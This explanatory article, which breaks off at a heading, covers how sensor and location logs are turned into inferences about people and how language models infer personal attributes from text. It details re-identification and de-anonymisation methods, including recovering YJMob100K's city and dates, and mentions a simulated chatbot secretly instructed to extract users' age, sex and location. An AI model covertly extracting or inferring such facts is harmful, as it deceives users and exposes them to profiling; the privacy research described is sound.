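# What language models can infer about people from sensor and location logs

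## What do assistants log, and what does it mean to infer a fact from a log?

Phones, cars, household devices and watches keep records of where their owners go and what they do. Inferring a fact from these records means working out something they do not contain, such as a person's job, income, illness or sometimes name. Privacy researchers in computer science have tried this with location data since the 2000s, and language models can now do much of the inference. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and often images, that answers questions and reasons in words. The assistants in phones, cars and homes run on such models. Many of them are agents, meaning that the model can use tools (web search, device controls, the user's files) over many steps.

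An assistant has to make some of these inferences to be useful. For example, it cannot tell someone when to leave for work without an idea of where they work. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) treats inference from people's conversations and activity traces as both the core of personalisation and a growing privacy risk.

### The records

*Show Me How You Move* (Gambs, Killijian and Núñez del Prado Cortez, 2011) divides a location record into four parts: an identifier for the device, a coordinate, a time, and additional information such as speed or the estimated accuracy of the position. The identifier may be a real name or a pseudonym, or it may be blank. A location trace is one device's records in time order.

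The examples below are invented and follow one woman on one Tuesday, in plainer words than a real log would use. Her phone's pseudonym is 7f3a, and her coordinates lie in the middle of the Atlantic, so no real house stands at them. The phone stores a position every five minutes:

```
7f3a  Tue 13:00  44.12410 -30.17206  accuracy  9 m  41 km/h
7f3a  Tue 13:05  44.11020 -30.19118  accuracy 14 m   0 km/h
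7f3a  Tue 13:10  44.11024 -30.19125  accuracy 22 m   0 km/h
```

Her car records its own doors, seats and controls, and so also something about who is inside:

```
Tue 12:44  driver door open; seat moves to memory position 2
Tue 12:52  front passenger door open; passenger belt fastened
Tue 13:05  engine off; both front doors open
```

Locks, lights and plugs at home produce on/off events:

```
Tue 07:37  front door locked
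Tue 15:20  front door unlocked
Tue 15:23  kettle plug on
```

Cameras and microphones produce pictures and sound, which a model can turn into short descriptions:

```
Tue 15:20  doorbell camera: one adult, carrying a pharmacy bag
Tue 19:02  kitchen speaker: request for a timer; second voice in room
```

A watch adds readings from the body:

```
Tue 06:30  slept 5 h 50 min; resting heart rate 61
Tue 13:40  heart rate 94; no steps in the past 15 minutes
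```

Each log is fairly uninteresting on its own. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) worry about wearables, home assistants and personal computers all feeding continuous streams of data into one model that can read a great deal at once.

### From a week of points to a guess

Recording one position every five minutes for seven days produces 2,016 raw points. The first step is to reduce these to stay points, the places where the device remained for some minutes. *Trackintel* (Martin, Hong and colleagues, 2022), an open-source programming library, does this by grouping consecutive points that stay within a set distance for a set time. Researchers choose both thresholds. *Mobility-Embedded POIs* (2026) uses 100 metres and five minutes, whereas *Learning Universal Human Mobility Patterns with a Foundation Model* (2025) keeps only stops of at least ten minutes.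 Under the five-minute rule, the woman's week shrinks to 21 stay points, including a wait at a level crossing.

A phone records a slightly different position each time it comes home, so the next step merges stays that lie close together, which reduces the 21 stays to eight places. Two of these are anchors, places a person returns to regularly, usually home or work. Simple rules can identify them. Martin and colleagues divide weekdays into hours of rest, work and leisure. They label the place where the person spends the most rest and leisure time as home, and the place where they spend the most working hours as work. Gambs and colleagues mention a cruder rule that labels the last stop before midnight as home. Either rule could easily label a hospital as a night nurse's home.

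The next step is to match each stay to a named place. The method in *Mobility-Embedded POIs* assigns a stay to a business or institution if the stay falls inside its outline on the map, and otherwise to the nearest centre within 100 metres. Any other stay is left unknown. *POIFormer* (2025), which deals with this matching step, notes that such methods can work poorly in complex urban areas. The woman's Tuesday stop is at a building with a pharmacy and a physiotherapist at street level and a cancer clinic upstairs. Her phone's position is uncertain by 14 to 22 metres, and latitude and longitude don't include the floor. The nearest-centre rule still assigns the stop to one of the three, in this case the clinic.

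The fourth step turns the list into prose. Xie, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *HiCoTraj*, write a diary with one line per visit and weekly totals underneath. For this week, part of it would read:

```
Tuesday (weekday)
08:01-12:40 (279 min)  Northfield School: Work
13:05-14:50 (105 min)  Harbour Cancer Clinic: Health
Week: 5 visits to Northfield School;
      2 visits to Harbour Cancer Clinic (Tue, Fri; 220 min)
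```

The labels "Work" and "Health" are themselves guesses. *IBAD* (2026) describes one way to make them, by sending a language model a single request per day with the nearby map features, a profile of the person's five most visited places and a fixed list of 18 activities to choose from.

The last step is to guess about the person. Xie and colleagues have the model first list facts, then describe habits, and then give an answer with a confidence score from 1 to 5 and some ranked alternatives. Given this diary, a model might answer, with confidence 4, that the person is a teacher aged 35 to 50 who has a middle income and is in treatment for cancer.

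She does teach. She is also 53 and healthy, and she drives her father to his treatment. The clue is in the car log, which records a passenger getting in at 12:52. The first step in processing the phone trace dropped the pickup, because the stop took only two minutes and the rule ignores any under five.

Code could find stay points and anchors long before language models were any good, so much of this chain is old. Interpretation took the most work. Gao and Wu (2026), in *LLMs for Human Mobility*, a survey of the field, name rule-based labelling and probabilistic models as the usual earlier tools. Somebody had to write the rules, check them against each new dataset and decide what the output meant. A language model can now choose the labels, write the diary and make the guess. Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, set out to measure how well language models handle bare coordinates without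 tools. A practical system can mostly avoid relying on that ability by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code, which an agent can run, and the place names to a map database. Finding the person behind the trace also used to be slow. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, describe it as hours of work for an experienced investigator, and they hand the whole chain to agents.

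### Stated facts, inferred facts and names

The log records that device 7f3a was at certain coordinates from 13:05 on Tuesday. Everything else is inferred, with widely varying certainty. She almost certainly entered the building. Her going upstairs is a guess, and her having cancer is a further guess that depends on it. If her calendar had contained "oncology, 13:15", the appointment would have been a stated fact, but the diagnosis would still have been an inference. Mireshghallah and Li similarly distinguish models that deduce personal facts from models that only gather facts already published. The distinction matters for protection because a person can delete a calendar entry, but to remove an inferred fact she would have to find every record that supports it.

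Attribute inference means guessing a fact about a person, such as age or religion, from data that does not explicitly include it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines it formally for written text. Each user has a text and a list of true values, one per attribute. The adversary puts the text into a prompt, the model returns a value for each attribute, and the adversary tries to maximise the share of correct values across all attributes and users. The same definition applies to logs if a diary of stays replaces the text.

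Re-identification is linking data without a name to a named person, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) treats it as a separate problem from inferring facts about someone. A model can correctly guess that the owner of 7f3a teaches without anyone knowing who she is, and a stranger can identify her without learning anything about her health. In practice, though, inferred facts can help identify a person. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes agents that combine weak clues, none of them identifying alone, with outside information that confirms them. "Teaches at Northfield School" fits perhaps sixty people and "lives on Alder Road" fits a hundred, but the two together may fit one. Re-identification also helps with inference because, as Thees and colleagues point out, once a trace has a name, every later point in it adds to a record of that person's life.

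European regulators have long separated these risks. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, published *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014), which assesses supposedly anonymous data by whether anyone can single out a person, link two records about her, or infer something about her. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which replaced the Working Party, keeps these three tests in draft guidelines. *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the last test as requiring that no "specific and meaningful inference" can be made about the person.

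An in-between case is what NIST, the US standards agency, described in 2023 as inference risk. Data without names can improve a guess about someone even when nobody can tell which record is hers. Suppose four devices spend their nights in one small building and all four visit the same clinic. Anyone with this data who knows that she lives there can infer that she probably visits the clinic, without knowing which device is hers.

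### Who might draw the inference

The adversary is whoever draws the unwanted inference, even a company that is only trying to personalise a service. Adversaries differ in what they can see. They also differ in whether they already know the log owner's name, and this determines which kind of inference threatens the owner.

| Adversary | What it can see | Does it know the name? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's operator | Whatever the device sends to its servers, often several kinds of log, plus the user's own requests | Usually, from the account |
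| An app | The sensors that the user has allowed it to read | Sometimes |
| A data buyer | Coordinates and times for many devices over weeks or months | No |
| A thief, of the device or of a server's data | Everything stored there | Usually |
| Someone in the household | Shared screens, the home hub's history, the car's recent destinations | Yes |

The data buyer gets its traces from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data, and is the only adversary in the table that normally has to re-identify someone first. A jealous partner already knows whose log it is, and can judge whether a guess is plausible by comparing it with what she told him she was doing. Courts could also obtain any log that an operator keeps. Mireshghallah and Li list legal proceedings among the ways that people's chats with assistants reach outsiders. Protections also differ by adversary. On-device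 processing, which means running the model on the user's own phone, car or home hub, mainly keeps raw data from the operator. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released, mainly constrains people who receive the released data.

### How researchers score a guess

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are right. It means little without a baseline, which is the accuracy reached without the log, for example by always guessing the most common answer.

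A model that uses location traces to infer whether people are married might be right about 600 of 1,000 people, or 60%. If 580 of them are married, a program that ignores the traces and always answers "married" would be right 58% of the time. Using the traces therefore adds only 20 correct answers.

Precision and recall show where those answers came from. Suppose the model wrote "not married" for 100 people, and 60 of them were in fact unmarried. Its precision on that answer, the share of such guesses that are right, is 60%. Its recall, the share of all unmarried people that it found, is 60 out of 420, or 14%. F1 combines the two:

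F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low, and here it is 0.23. For the answer "married", the model's F1 is 0.73. The average of the two is 0.48, compared with 0.37 for a program that always answers "married", so the model extracted very little information from the traces. Studies often report accuracy and F1 together for this reason. When F1 is much lower than accuracy, the model is often giving the most common answer for nearly everyone.

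Some studies let the model give three ranked answers and count a success if the truth is among them. This measure, top-3 accuracy, is reasonable when the adversary can check candidates, but the baseline must also get three guesses. With six income brackets, three different brackets picked at random include the right one half the time.

When a fact is rare, a model can infer something useful from a log even if its accuracy is below the baseline. Say that 10 of the 1,000 people have cancer, and that the model flags 40 people because of clinic visits, 8 of them correctly. It has made 34 mistakes (32 false alarms and 2 misses), so its accuracy is 96.6%, compared with 99% for a program that always prints "healthy". Yet a person the model flags is twenty times as likely to have cancer as a person picked at random, and an insurer might well pay for the list of flagged people.

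Thees and colleagues score each re-identification attempt as full (one named person), partial (the right household, with several people in it) or none. Since the agent may decline to answer, precision covers only the names it gives. The success rate depends on whether the denominator is everyone in the test or only the people a careful human search could have found.

The 32 healthy people on the cancer list would include the teacher. An insurer or employer who acted on it would treat her as ill, and she could hardly correct an entry that she had never seen. A wrong name harms two people in a similar way, because it attaches one person's movements to somebody else. The confidence score makes matters worse, because the model wrote the "4 out of 5" itself, and nobody can tell what probability it corresponds to until someone checks how often the model's fours are true. The obvious remedy is to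 decline to answer, and *Learning Universal Human Mobility Patterns with a Foundation Model* does leave unclear traces unclassified to avoid mislabelling them. The EDPB asks whether a technique gives an answer precise and reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat her differently. That is a sensible test of whether data are anonymous, but a careless buyer may treat her differently even when the answer is imprecise and unreliable.

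## How identifying is a location trace on its own?

Someone who buys trace 7f3a without a name may still find out whose it is, because few people move around in the same way. Long before language models could help with the search, privacy researchers measured how distinctive people's movements are. Their usual measure is uniqueness (some papers write "unicity"), the share of people in a dataset whose trace is the only one containing a few points picked at random from it. A point is a place with a time, such as "near Northfield School on Tuesday between 08:00 and 09:00".

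To compute it, a researcher picks a person, draws *p* points at random from her trace, and counts the traces in the dataset that contain all of them. If hers is the only one, she is unique with *p* points. Repeating this over many people gives:

uniqueness with *p* points = people whose *p* points occur together in no other trace / people tested

In an invented dataset of 10,000 phones, 90 are near the school on Tuesday morning. Four of those are near the harbour clinic that afternoon, and only 7f3a is also near a certain supermarket on Thursday evening. The three points together make the teacher's trace unique, but the first two leave four candidates.

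*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo, Verleysen and Blondel, 2013) made the measure famous, using the phone records of 1.5 million people over 15 months. These records include the nearest antenna only when someone calls or texts, so they are much patchier than GPS. Even so, two random points singled out about half of the people and four singled out 95%, according to *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing*, a survey of the field by Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues (2019).

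Other kinds of record give similar results. According to Fiore and colleagues, four card payments were enough to single out 90% of 1.1 million shoppers. High earners were 1.7 times as likely to be unique as low earners, perhaps because they visit a wider range of shops. In three sets of GPS traces, two points were enough to single out everyone, but the largest set covered only 536 taxis.

### Blurring the data and enlarging the crowd

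The obvious defence is to make the data coarser. De Montjoye and colleagues tried larger areas and longer time slots, and found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution. If *c* is the factor by which the data become coarser, then:

uniqueness after ≈ uniqueness before × c^(−1/10)

Making data ten times coarser keeps about 79% of the uniqueness (10^(−1/10) ≈ 0.794), so 95% becomes roughly 75%. Making it a hundred times coarser keeps 63%. Halving the uniqueness takes data 1,024 times coarser, which would turn a one-hour time slot into six weeks. The rule was fitted to one kind of data and must fail at the extremes, since a dataset with a single cell for the whole country identifies nobody, but it explains why modest rounding achieves so little. Coarsening is even less effective against an adversary who knows a whole day's movements. *There goes Wally* (2018) put the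 chance of a unique match above 90% for places as coarse as 5 km, whatever the time resolution.

Adding more people to the dataset should also make each person harder to single out, though researchers have disagreed about how much. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that in a dataset of about 20 million people, four points would single out only 1% of them. If he was right, the 95% figure was mostly due to small datasets.

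*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) used three months of phone records for a million people, with places known to about a square kilometre and times to the hour. It measured the share of people whom a few of these points would single out in random samples of increasing size. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in a sample of a million. With four points, the share among a million was 98%.

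They went beyond a million people in two ways. One was a simulation that gives each artificial person ten neighbouring antennas and a number of records, then draws times and places to match the real population's daily rhythm and its tendency to spend most of its time in a few places. It produced the paper's main estimate, that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. The simulation probably overestimates uniqueness slightly, because it gives 99% for 20 million people, whereas the real data gave 98% for one million, and uniqueness can only fall as a dataset grows. When they varied the assumptions, the 20 million figure averaged 88% and dropped as low as 43%.

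Farzanehfar and colleagues also proved a lower bound on uniqueness in larger populations. Each person who joins a dataset lowers uniqueness slightly less than the person before, so a straight line that continues the decline measured near one million people must fall faster than the true curve. With four points, that line loses about 1.3 percentage points per additional million people and reaches 22% at 60 million. With five points, the bound at 60 million is 87%. They also ran El Emam's method on their own records. It predicted 30% uniqueness for two points among a million people, but the measured value was about 70%. The method gives the lowest possible estimate because it assumes that everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person in the data.

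The gap between 22% and 93% is wide, and nobody has measured uniqueness directly on 60 million people. But even the lower bound is more than four times the 5% maximum re-identification risk that the United Nations' humanitarian data centre accepts.

### Home and work

Real adversaries are more likely to know roughly where someone lives and works than where she was at four random moments. Home and work are also the easiest places to extract from a trace.

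Zang and Bolot (2011), in *Anonymization Of Location Data Does Not Work*, used more than 30 billion call records to list the most visited places of 25 million American phone users. Fiore and colleagues report that the most visited place alone identified nobody, while the top three singled out half of the users when the places were network cells and 85% at the finest resolution. The top two singled out 5% when the places were postcode-sized areas. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* reports that the two most visited phone towers, which will usually be those near home and work, single out up to 35% of users.

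Golle and Partridge (2009), in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, estimated the size of each person's anonymity set, the group of people who share the same pair of home and work locations. They used US Census Bureau data on 103 million workers in 42 states. The data were synthetic, meaning that the Bureau generated artificial records that preserve real commuting patterns.

| Precision of home and work | Median number of people sharing the pair | Number for the most exposed 5% |
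|---|---|---|
| Census block (often one city block) | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract (about 1,500 resident workers) | 21 | 1 |
| County | 34,980 | 92 or fewer |

Most American workers are the only person with their particular pair of home and work census blocks. When the locations are known only to the census tract, 5% are still unique. Commuting makes people easier to identify, because the 94% of workers who live and work in different tracts share their pair with far fewer people than those who live and work in the same tract.

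These figures don't follow the one-tenth rule. The share of unique people falls at least tenfold between the block and the tract, and under the rule a tenfold drop would require data ten billion times coarser. This is probably because each of the four random points also includes a time of day, which rules out more people. A home and workplace include no times, so nothing distinguishes neighbours once the areas are large enough for them to share both. Coarse data can therefore protect someone fairly well from an adversary who knows only where she lives and works, but not from one who has also seen her around town.

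### From a unique trace to a name

A trace is unique if it is the only one that fits the known points. To name its owner, an adversary still needs another source that links a name to the same places and times. Golle and Partridge concede that there may be no directory that lists a given pair of home and workplace, but they assume the worst because nobody can know in advance what data an adversary will have.

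The outside source needed to identify someone in location data can be as trivial as a gossip blog. New York's taxi regulator released records of every yellow cab ride in 2013, with pseudonyms in place of real identifiers. Fiore and colleagues describe how an analyst named Tockar searched gossip blogs for the times and places where celebrities had taken cabs. He matched these to rides in the data and could then see where the celebrities had gone and how much they had tipped.

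Uniqueness tests also make the adversary's task easier, because they draw the known points from the dataset under attack. If the teacher made no calls at the clinic, someone who saw her there at two o'clock has a point that her phone record doesn't contain. Success rates are much lower when researchers match two independent sources. In Singapore, researchers who compared phone records with transit cards expected to match about 8% of users correctly after a week and 33% after a month. A Chinese study used the phone records of more than two million people and traces that some of them had left in other apps, with the correct matches known. Fiore and colleagues report that existing methods were right well under 20% of the time, even with dozens of points, and that the best new method reached 40%. The sources recorded conflicting places and times for the same people, and much of each trace was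 missing.

*Inference Attacks on Location Tracks* (Krumm, 2007) tried to identify drivers by name from their GPS data. Krumm lent GPS receivers to Microsoft colleagues and their adult relatives, and collected at least two weeks of driving data from each of 172 people. Of the four rules he tried for finding a driver's home, the best took the median location of the last destination before 3 a.m. each day. Its estimate was within 61 metres of the true address for half the drivers. The most sophisticated rule used a learned estimate of when people tend to be home, and typically missed by more than two kilometres.

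Krumm then looked up each estimated home in a free online phone book and took the nearest listed name. With the four rules, this correctly identified 8, 9, 9 and 2 of the 172 drivers, about 5% at best.

Most of the failures came after the home was found. The phone book listed only 33% of the drivers under their own address, so even perfect coordinates would have identified about 57 of them. Another 13% lived in buildings with several homes, where a parked car can't show which home is theirs. The software that turned coordinates into addresses was also inaccurate, because it guessed house numbers by spacing them evenly along a street. It matched only 1.2% of recorded positions to the driver's true address, although drivers must have spent far more than 1.2% of their time at home.

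Even in 2007, a computer could find someone's home with little computation. The harder part was looking people up in incomplete records, checking several sources and deciding between candidates. Krumm notes that an attacker with only a few victims could do this by hand or watch the neighbourhood. Thees and colleagues have since used agents for the identification work.

### How YJMob100K lost its map and its calendar

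If identifying someone from a trace depends on matching it to outside information, a publisher could try to prevent the match by hiding where and when the trace was recorded. Yahoo Japan did this with *YJMob100K* (Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of the movements of 100,000 phone users over 75 days, published so that researchers could test programs that predict where people will go next. It gives positions in 500-metre cells and times in half-hour steps, numbers the days from 0 to 74 instead of dating them, and describes the city only as a highly populated metropolitan area in Japan. An ethics office at New York University decided that, without dates and coordinates, the data did not count as research on human subjects under US federal rules.

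Pintér (2024), in *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, identified the city eight months later, more or less by looking at it:

1. He plotted the amount of activity in every cell. The result was a square 100 kilometres wide with a dense core, visible roads and large empty areas.
2. Japan's five largest cities all lie near the sea, so the empty areas were probably water. Once he had rotated the picture by 180 degrees and mirrored it, they matched Ise Bay and Mikawa Bay, near Nagoya.
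3. He reduced the picture to a black-and-white silhouette and had a program slide it over a map of the coast to find the best fit. He also had to stretch the map by 10% in one direction and shrink it by 10% in the other.
4. He took each person's most active cell at night as home and compared the number of homes in each town with the 2020 census. The correlation was 0.89.

The method still worked when he merged the cells into squares of 4 kilometres, after some adjustment.

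In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) automated the search for the city. They compared the hidden grid, in each of eight possible rotations and reflections, with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. Nagoya matched almost perfectly. They then shifted the grid over the map until the match stopped improving. They describe the result as accurate to the metre, but Pintér estimates that his own result could be off by up to 500 metres, which seems more realistic. The data give each person's position only to within a 500-metre cell.

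Mishra and colleagues then worked out the dates, which Pintér had not attempted:

1. In the ten busiest residential cells, they counted the people present in each half hour and let a standard algorithm sort the 75 days into two groups. One group had sharp morning and evening peaks, as on working days. The other was flatter.
2. The groups mostly alternated in runs of five working days and two days off, which made day 0 a Sunday.
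3. Five days off fell outside weekends. Days 1, 8, 29 and 50 were Mondays, and day 37 was a Tuesday.
4. They searched the Japanese holiday calendar from 2015 to 2024 for a Tuesday holiday with the four Monday holidays at the right distances. Only one sequence fitted, and its Tuesday was 22 October 2019, the holiday for the new emperor's enthronement ceremony. Day 0 was therefore 15 September 2019.
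5. Day 27, when activity collapsed, became 12 October 2019, the day Typhoon Hagibis struck Japan.

Yabe and colleagues, who published the data, had helped with the last check by advising users to leave out day 27 because of a natural disaster. They said they could not describe the disaster without giving away the location.

Mishra and colleagues also matched peaks of activity at a Nagoya exhibition hall to six public events there. This evidence is weaker than the holiday evidence, which is convincing enough without it, because the coordinates they give for the hall don't match the grid cell they give for it. The coordinates are nearly 40 kilometres from the centre of the grid, while the cell is about 16 kilometres from it.

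With the map and calendar restored, one random point singled out 13% of the 100,000 people, and two points singled out 97%. If the adversary knew the times only approximately, two points singled out between 75% and 90%. The combination of home and work cells was unique for 68% of people. Adding one more regular place raised this to 91%, and adding two raised it to 98%. Among people who visited any cells containing a sensitive venue, such as a hospital or a place of worship, the three such cells they visited most were a unique combination for more than half. But a 500-metre cell in a city contains many other buildings, so a visit to the cell is weak evidence that someone went to the hospital. The study did not include any attempt to name people.

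The 68% measures uniqueness within the released data, not the whole city, so it is less alarming than it looks next to the American figures. Pintér estimates that the data cover about 1% of residents. Suppose 20 people in Nagoya share a particular home cell and work cell, and one of them is in the data. The chance that none of the other 19 is also in the data is 0.99 to the power of 19, or 83%. The person in the data will probably look unique, but an adversary who sees the trace has a one in twenty chance of picking the right resident. Someone who already knows that the person is in the data, such as a partner who has seen the app on the person's phone, doesn't have this problem.

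Nagoya remained recognisable when Mishra and colleagues added noise to the positions, which is the usual next suggestion. Pintér also mentions the more drastic option of publishing only the distances between places, without their locations. But even the pattern of trips can be distinctive. *Quantifying Privacy Loss of Human Mobility Graph Topology* examined 1,500 phones over an average of 430 days, with every place and time deleted, leaving only the network of connections between stops. The network of the ten most visited places was unique for 93% of the phones. The figure would be lower in a national dataset, because this sample was small and covered a long period.

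### Who holds location traces

Phone networks, navigation companies, banks and transport operators all collect location traces as part of their business, and some are careful with them. Fiore and colleagues mention that Transport for London tracked passengers' phones through the Underground's Wi-Fi, then refused a request to release the pseudonymous data because people might be re-identified.

Data brokers sell location traces collected from phones. Serrano describes the usual route in the essay *Privacy Risks in the Collection, Brokerage, and Use of Geospatial Location Data*. An app gets permission to read the phone's location, and advertising code inside the app copies the coordinates to an aggregator. The aggregator combines them with data from thousands of other sources and sells the result. Customers include advertisers, retailers studying foot traffic and, in the United States, government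 agencies that would otherwise need a warrant. Thees and colleagues cite one broker's file that journalists obtained, which held more than 50 billion positions from 12 million American phones over a few months.

Location data that brokers sell as anonymous is usually much less protected than the Nagoya release. According to Thees and colleagues, brokers remove names and other direct identifiers but leave the trace at full resolution, often with details of the device attached. The buyer doesn't have to work out which places and dates the trace covers, and can start by finding the person's home, as Krumm did.

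The US Federal Trade Commission sued the broker Kochava in August 2022 for selling data that tracked people at reproductive health clinics and places of worship. On 3 December 2024 it announced actions against two more brokers, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, accusing both of selling data that revealed visits to sensitive places. It also accused Mobilewalla of collecting locations from the automated auctions for advertising space on phones, where bidders can gather data about people even if they never win. The resulting orders restrict the sale of sensitive location data, but Gravy's makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

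In January 2025, as those orders were becoming final, Gravy's parent company disclosed that an intruder had taken files from its cloud storage. Samples with tens of millions of location points appeared online. An FTC order can stop a company from selling a trace, but it has no effect on a stranger who has already downloaded it. People also can't change their homes and workplaces as easily as they can change a leaked password.

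The same month, the FTC accused General Motors of collecting and selling data on drivers' precise locations and driving behaviour without their informed consent. The FTC's proposed order barred the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Carmakers can now collect the same kind of record with equipment already in the car, whereas Krumm had to lend his drivers GPS receivers and enter them in a draw for a music player.

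## How well do language models infer personal facts from text?

Matching can attach a name to a trace, but inferring what sort of person left it takes general knowledge. Language models have plenty of it because people have written so much about their own lives. Most of the evidence on how well models infer personal facts comes from text, including forum comments, chatbot conversations and the wording of advertisements. This research is the best starting point for judging what a model could infer from a diary of stays, but there is little of it. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 AI privacy papers from 2016 to 2025, and fewer than 8% covered inference by models or two other neglected risks.

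### Combining weak clues

Suppose someone posts this comment under a pseudonym:

> Ten minutes behind a tram with the messages melting in the boot, and thirty prelims still to mark.

In Scotland and parts of Ireland, "messages" can mean groceries. Edinburgh, Dublin and Manchester have trams, but Glasgow doesn't. Scottish schools call their practice exams prelims. A model that has learned these facts can combine them to rank the places where someone who writes about messages, trams and prelims might live.

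The table gives a simplified version of the reasoning, assuming that the writer is equally likely to come from any of four cities. The numbers are invented and represent how likely a resident of each city is to produce each clue.

| City | "Messages" | Tram | "Prelims" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | 30 | 20 | 40 | 24,000 | 91% |
| Glasgow | 40 | 1 | 40 | 1,600 | 6% |
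| Dublin | 20 | 20 | 2 | 800 | 3% |
| Manchester | 1 | 20 | 5 | 100 | under 1% |

"Messages" alone would favour Glasgow, the tram fits three cities equally well, and "prelims" doesn't distinguish Edinburgh from Glasgow. Together, the clues point clearly to Edinburgh. Multiplying the numbers assumes that the clues are independent, so it would wrongly identify a Glaswegian on a day trip to Edinburgh as a resident. A language model can reach a similar ranking by reasoning about the clues in words, without filling in a table like this.

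The comment also suggests that the writer teaches in a secondary school and therefore has a degree, but it contains no evidence of the writer's sex. A model that has to answer will probably guess "female", since most secondary teachers in Scotland are women. That guess is more likely right than wrong, but the model would make the same guess for any secondary teacher there.

### What GPT-4 inferred from Reddit

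*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive test of how well language models infer personal facts from text. Nine models guessed eight personal attributes from 5,814 comments by 520 random Reddit users, taken from forums where people were likely to reveal something about themselves. In an illustrative example, GPT-4 infers that a commuter is in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with that city.

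GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (97.8%), place of birth (92.7%) and relationship status (91.5%), and less accurate for location (86.2%), age (78.3%), occupation (71.6%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%). The location result is probably the most impressive, because a random guess would be right about half the time for sex but almost never for location.

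Staab and colleagues labelled the Reddit profiles by reading them, rather than asking the users for the true answers. This took about 112 hours, and they rated how certain they were of each fact. They could see the forum names, which the models could not, and could use search engines for the hardest cases. The test included only the 1,066 facts they were at least "quite certain" of. A second person labelled about a quarter of the data, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 facts that both were sure about.

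The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about facts that the reader could work out. The test covered about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people). GPT-4's accuracy on the rest, which were presumably harder, is unknown. About a quarter of the labelled facts were at the lowest level of difficulty, which included cases where people more or less stated the answer, such as by mentioning that they had a master's degree.

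The 95.2% accuracy for three guesses overstates performance even more. Sex made up about a quarter of the facts tested and had only two possible answers, so three guesses would almost always include the right one. Similarly, in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's accuracy at guessing how often people receive emotional support rose from 39.6% with one guess to 81.1% with three, mostly because there were so few possible answers.

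Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on tweets by 1,900 people whose gender was on record, half of them women. It identified the gender of 90.2% correctly without training on the task. The best program in a 2018 competition on similar data had reached 82.2% after training on examples. This test is better evidence of the model's ability than the Reddit test, but it covers only gender.

GPT-4 was about 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human readers. It took between 5 and 20 seconds per profile, and one person could run many copies at once. For an adversary with a million profiles, the speed and low cost probably matter more than a few points of accuracy.

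An assistant can also infer personal facts by asking questions. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with secret instructions to find out users' age, sex and place of residence. It guessed 59% of these facts correctly, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them.

### What ChatGPT histories reveal

A more demanding test compares the model's guesses with what people report about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, ran such a test with 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, education or habits. People seldom stated their age or gender.

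The researchers then tried to remove the obvious clues. A program replaced details such as names and locations with generic labels, according to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which uses the same donations to study health privacy. Zaman and Garimella also used Llama 3.3, a model from Meta that anyone can download, to find and delete messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. The same model then guessed each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages.

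The results below use weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the possible answers, weighting each by the number of people it applies to. The trained program is a conventional machine-learning model that learned from labelled examples.

| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Trained program | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
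| Age, in four brackets | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The gains look smaller in plain accuracy, which can be calculated from the detailed results. The model was right about gender for 76% of people, whereas always answering "male" would have been right for 66%. The corresponding figures for age are 52% and 40%. Country was much easier, at 81% against 43%, although the model could name any country. This is partly because Brazilians tend to write in Portuguese, and deleting personal statements doesn't hide the language.

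When the model correctly identified someone's country or gender, it had typically reached that answer within the first 5% of their messages. For age, it typically needed 70%. Deleting old conversations would therefore do little to hide someone's country or gender unless they deleted nearly all of them.

The model correctly identified 89% of the men but half of the women and about half of the Pakistanis. It correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time. In its explanations, it treated technical questions as a sign of being male or Western, fluent English as a sign of being American, and modern interests as a sign of youth. These explanations fit the errors well, though a model's explanation isn't always the real reason for its answer. A Pakistani woman who asks ChatGPT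 about Linux may therefore be hard to profile correctly, but an advertiser could still treat her as an American man.

Llama 3.3 is well behind the best current models, so these figures probably understate what an adversary could do now. The donors were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, which may have made some of them easier to classify.

### Profiles from advertisements

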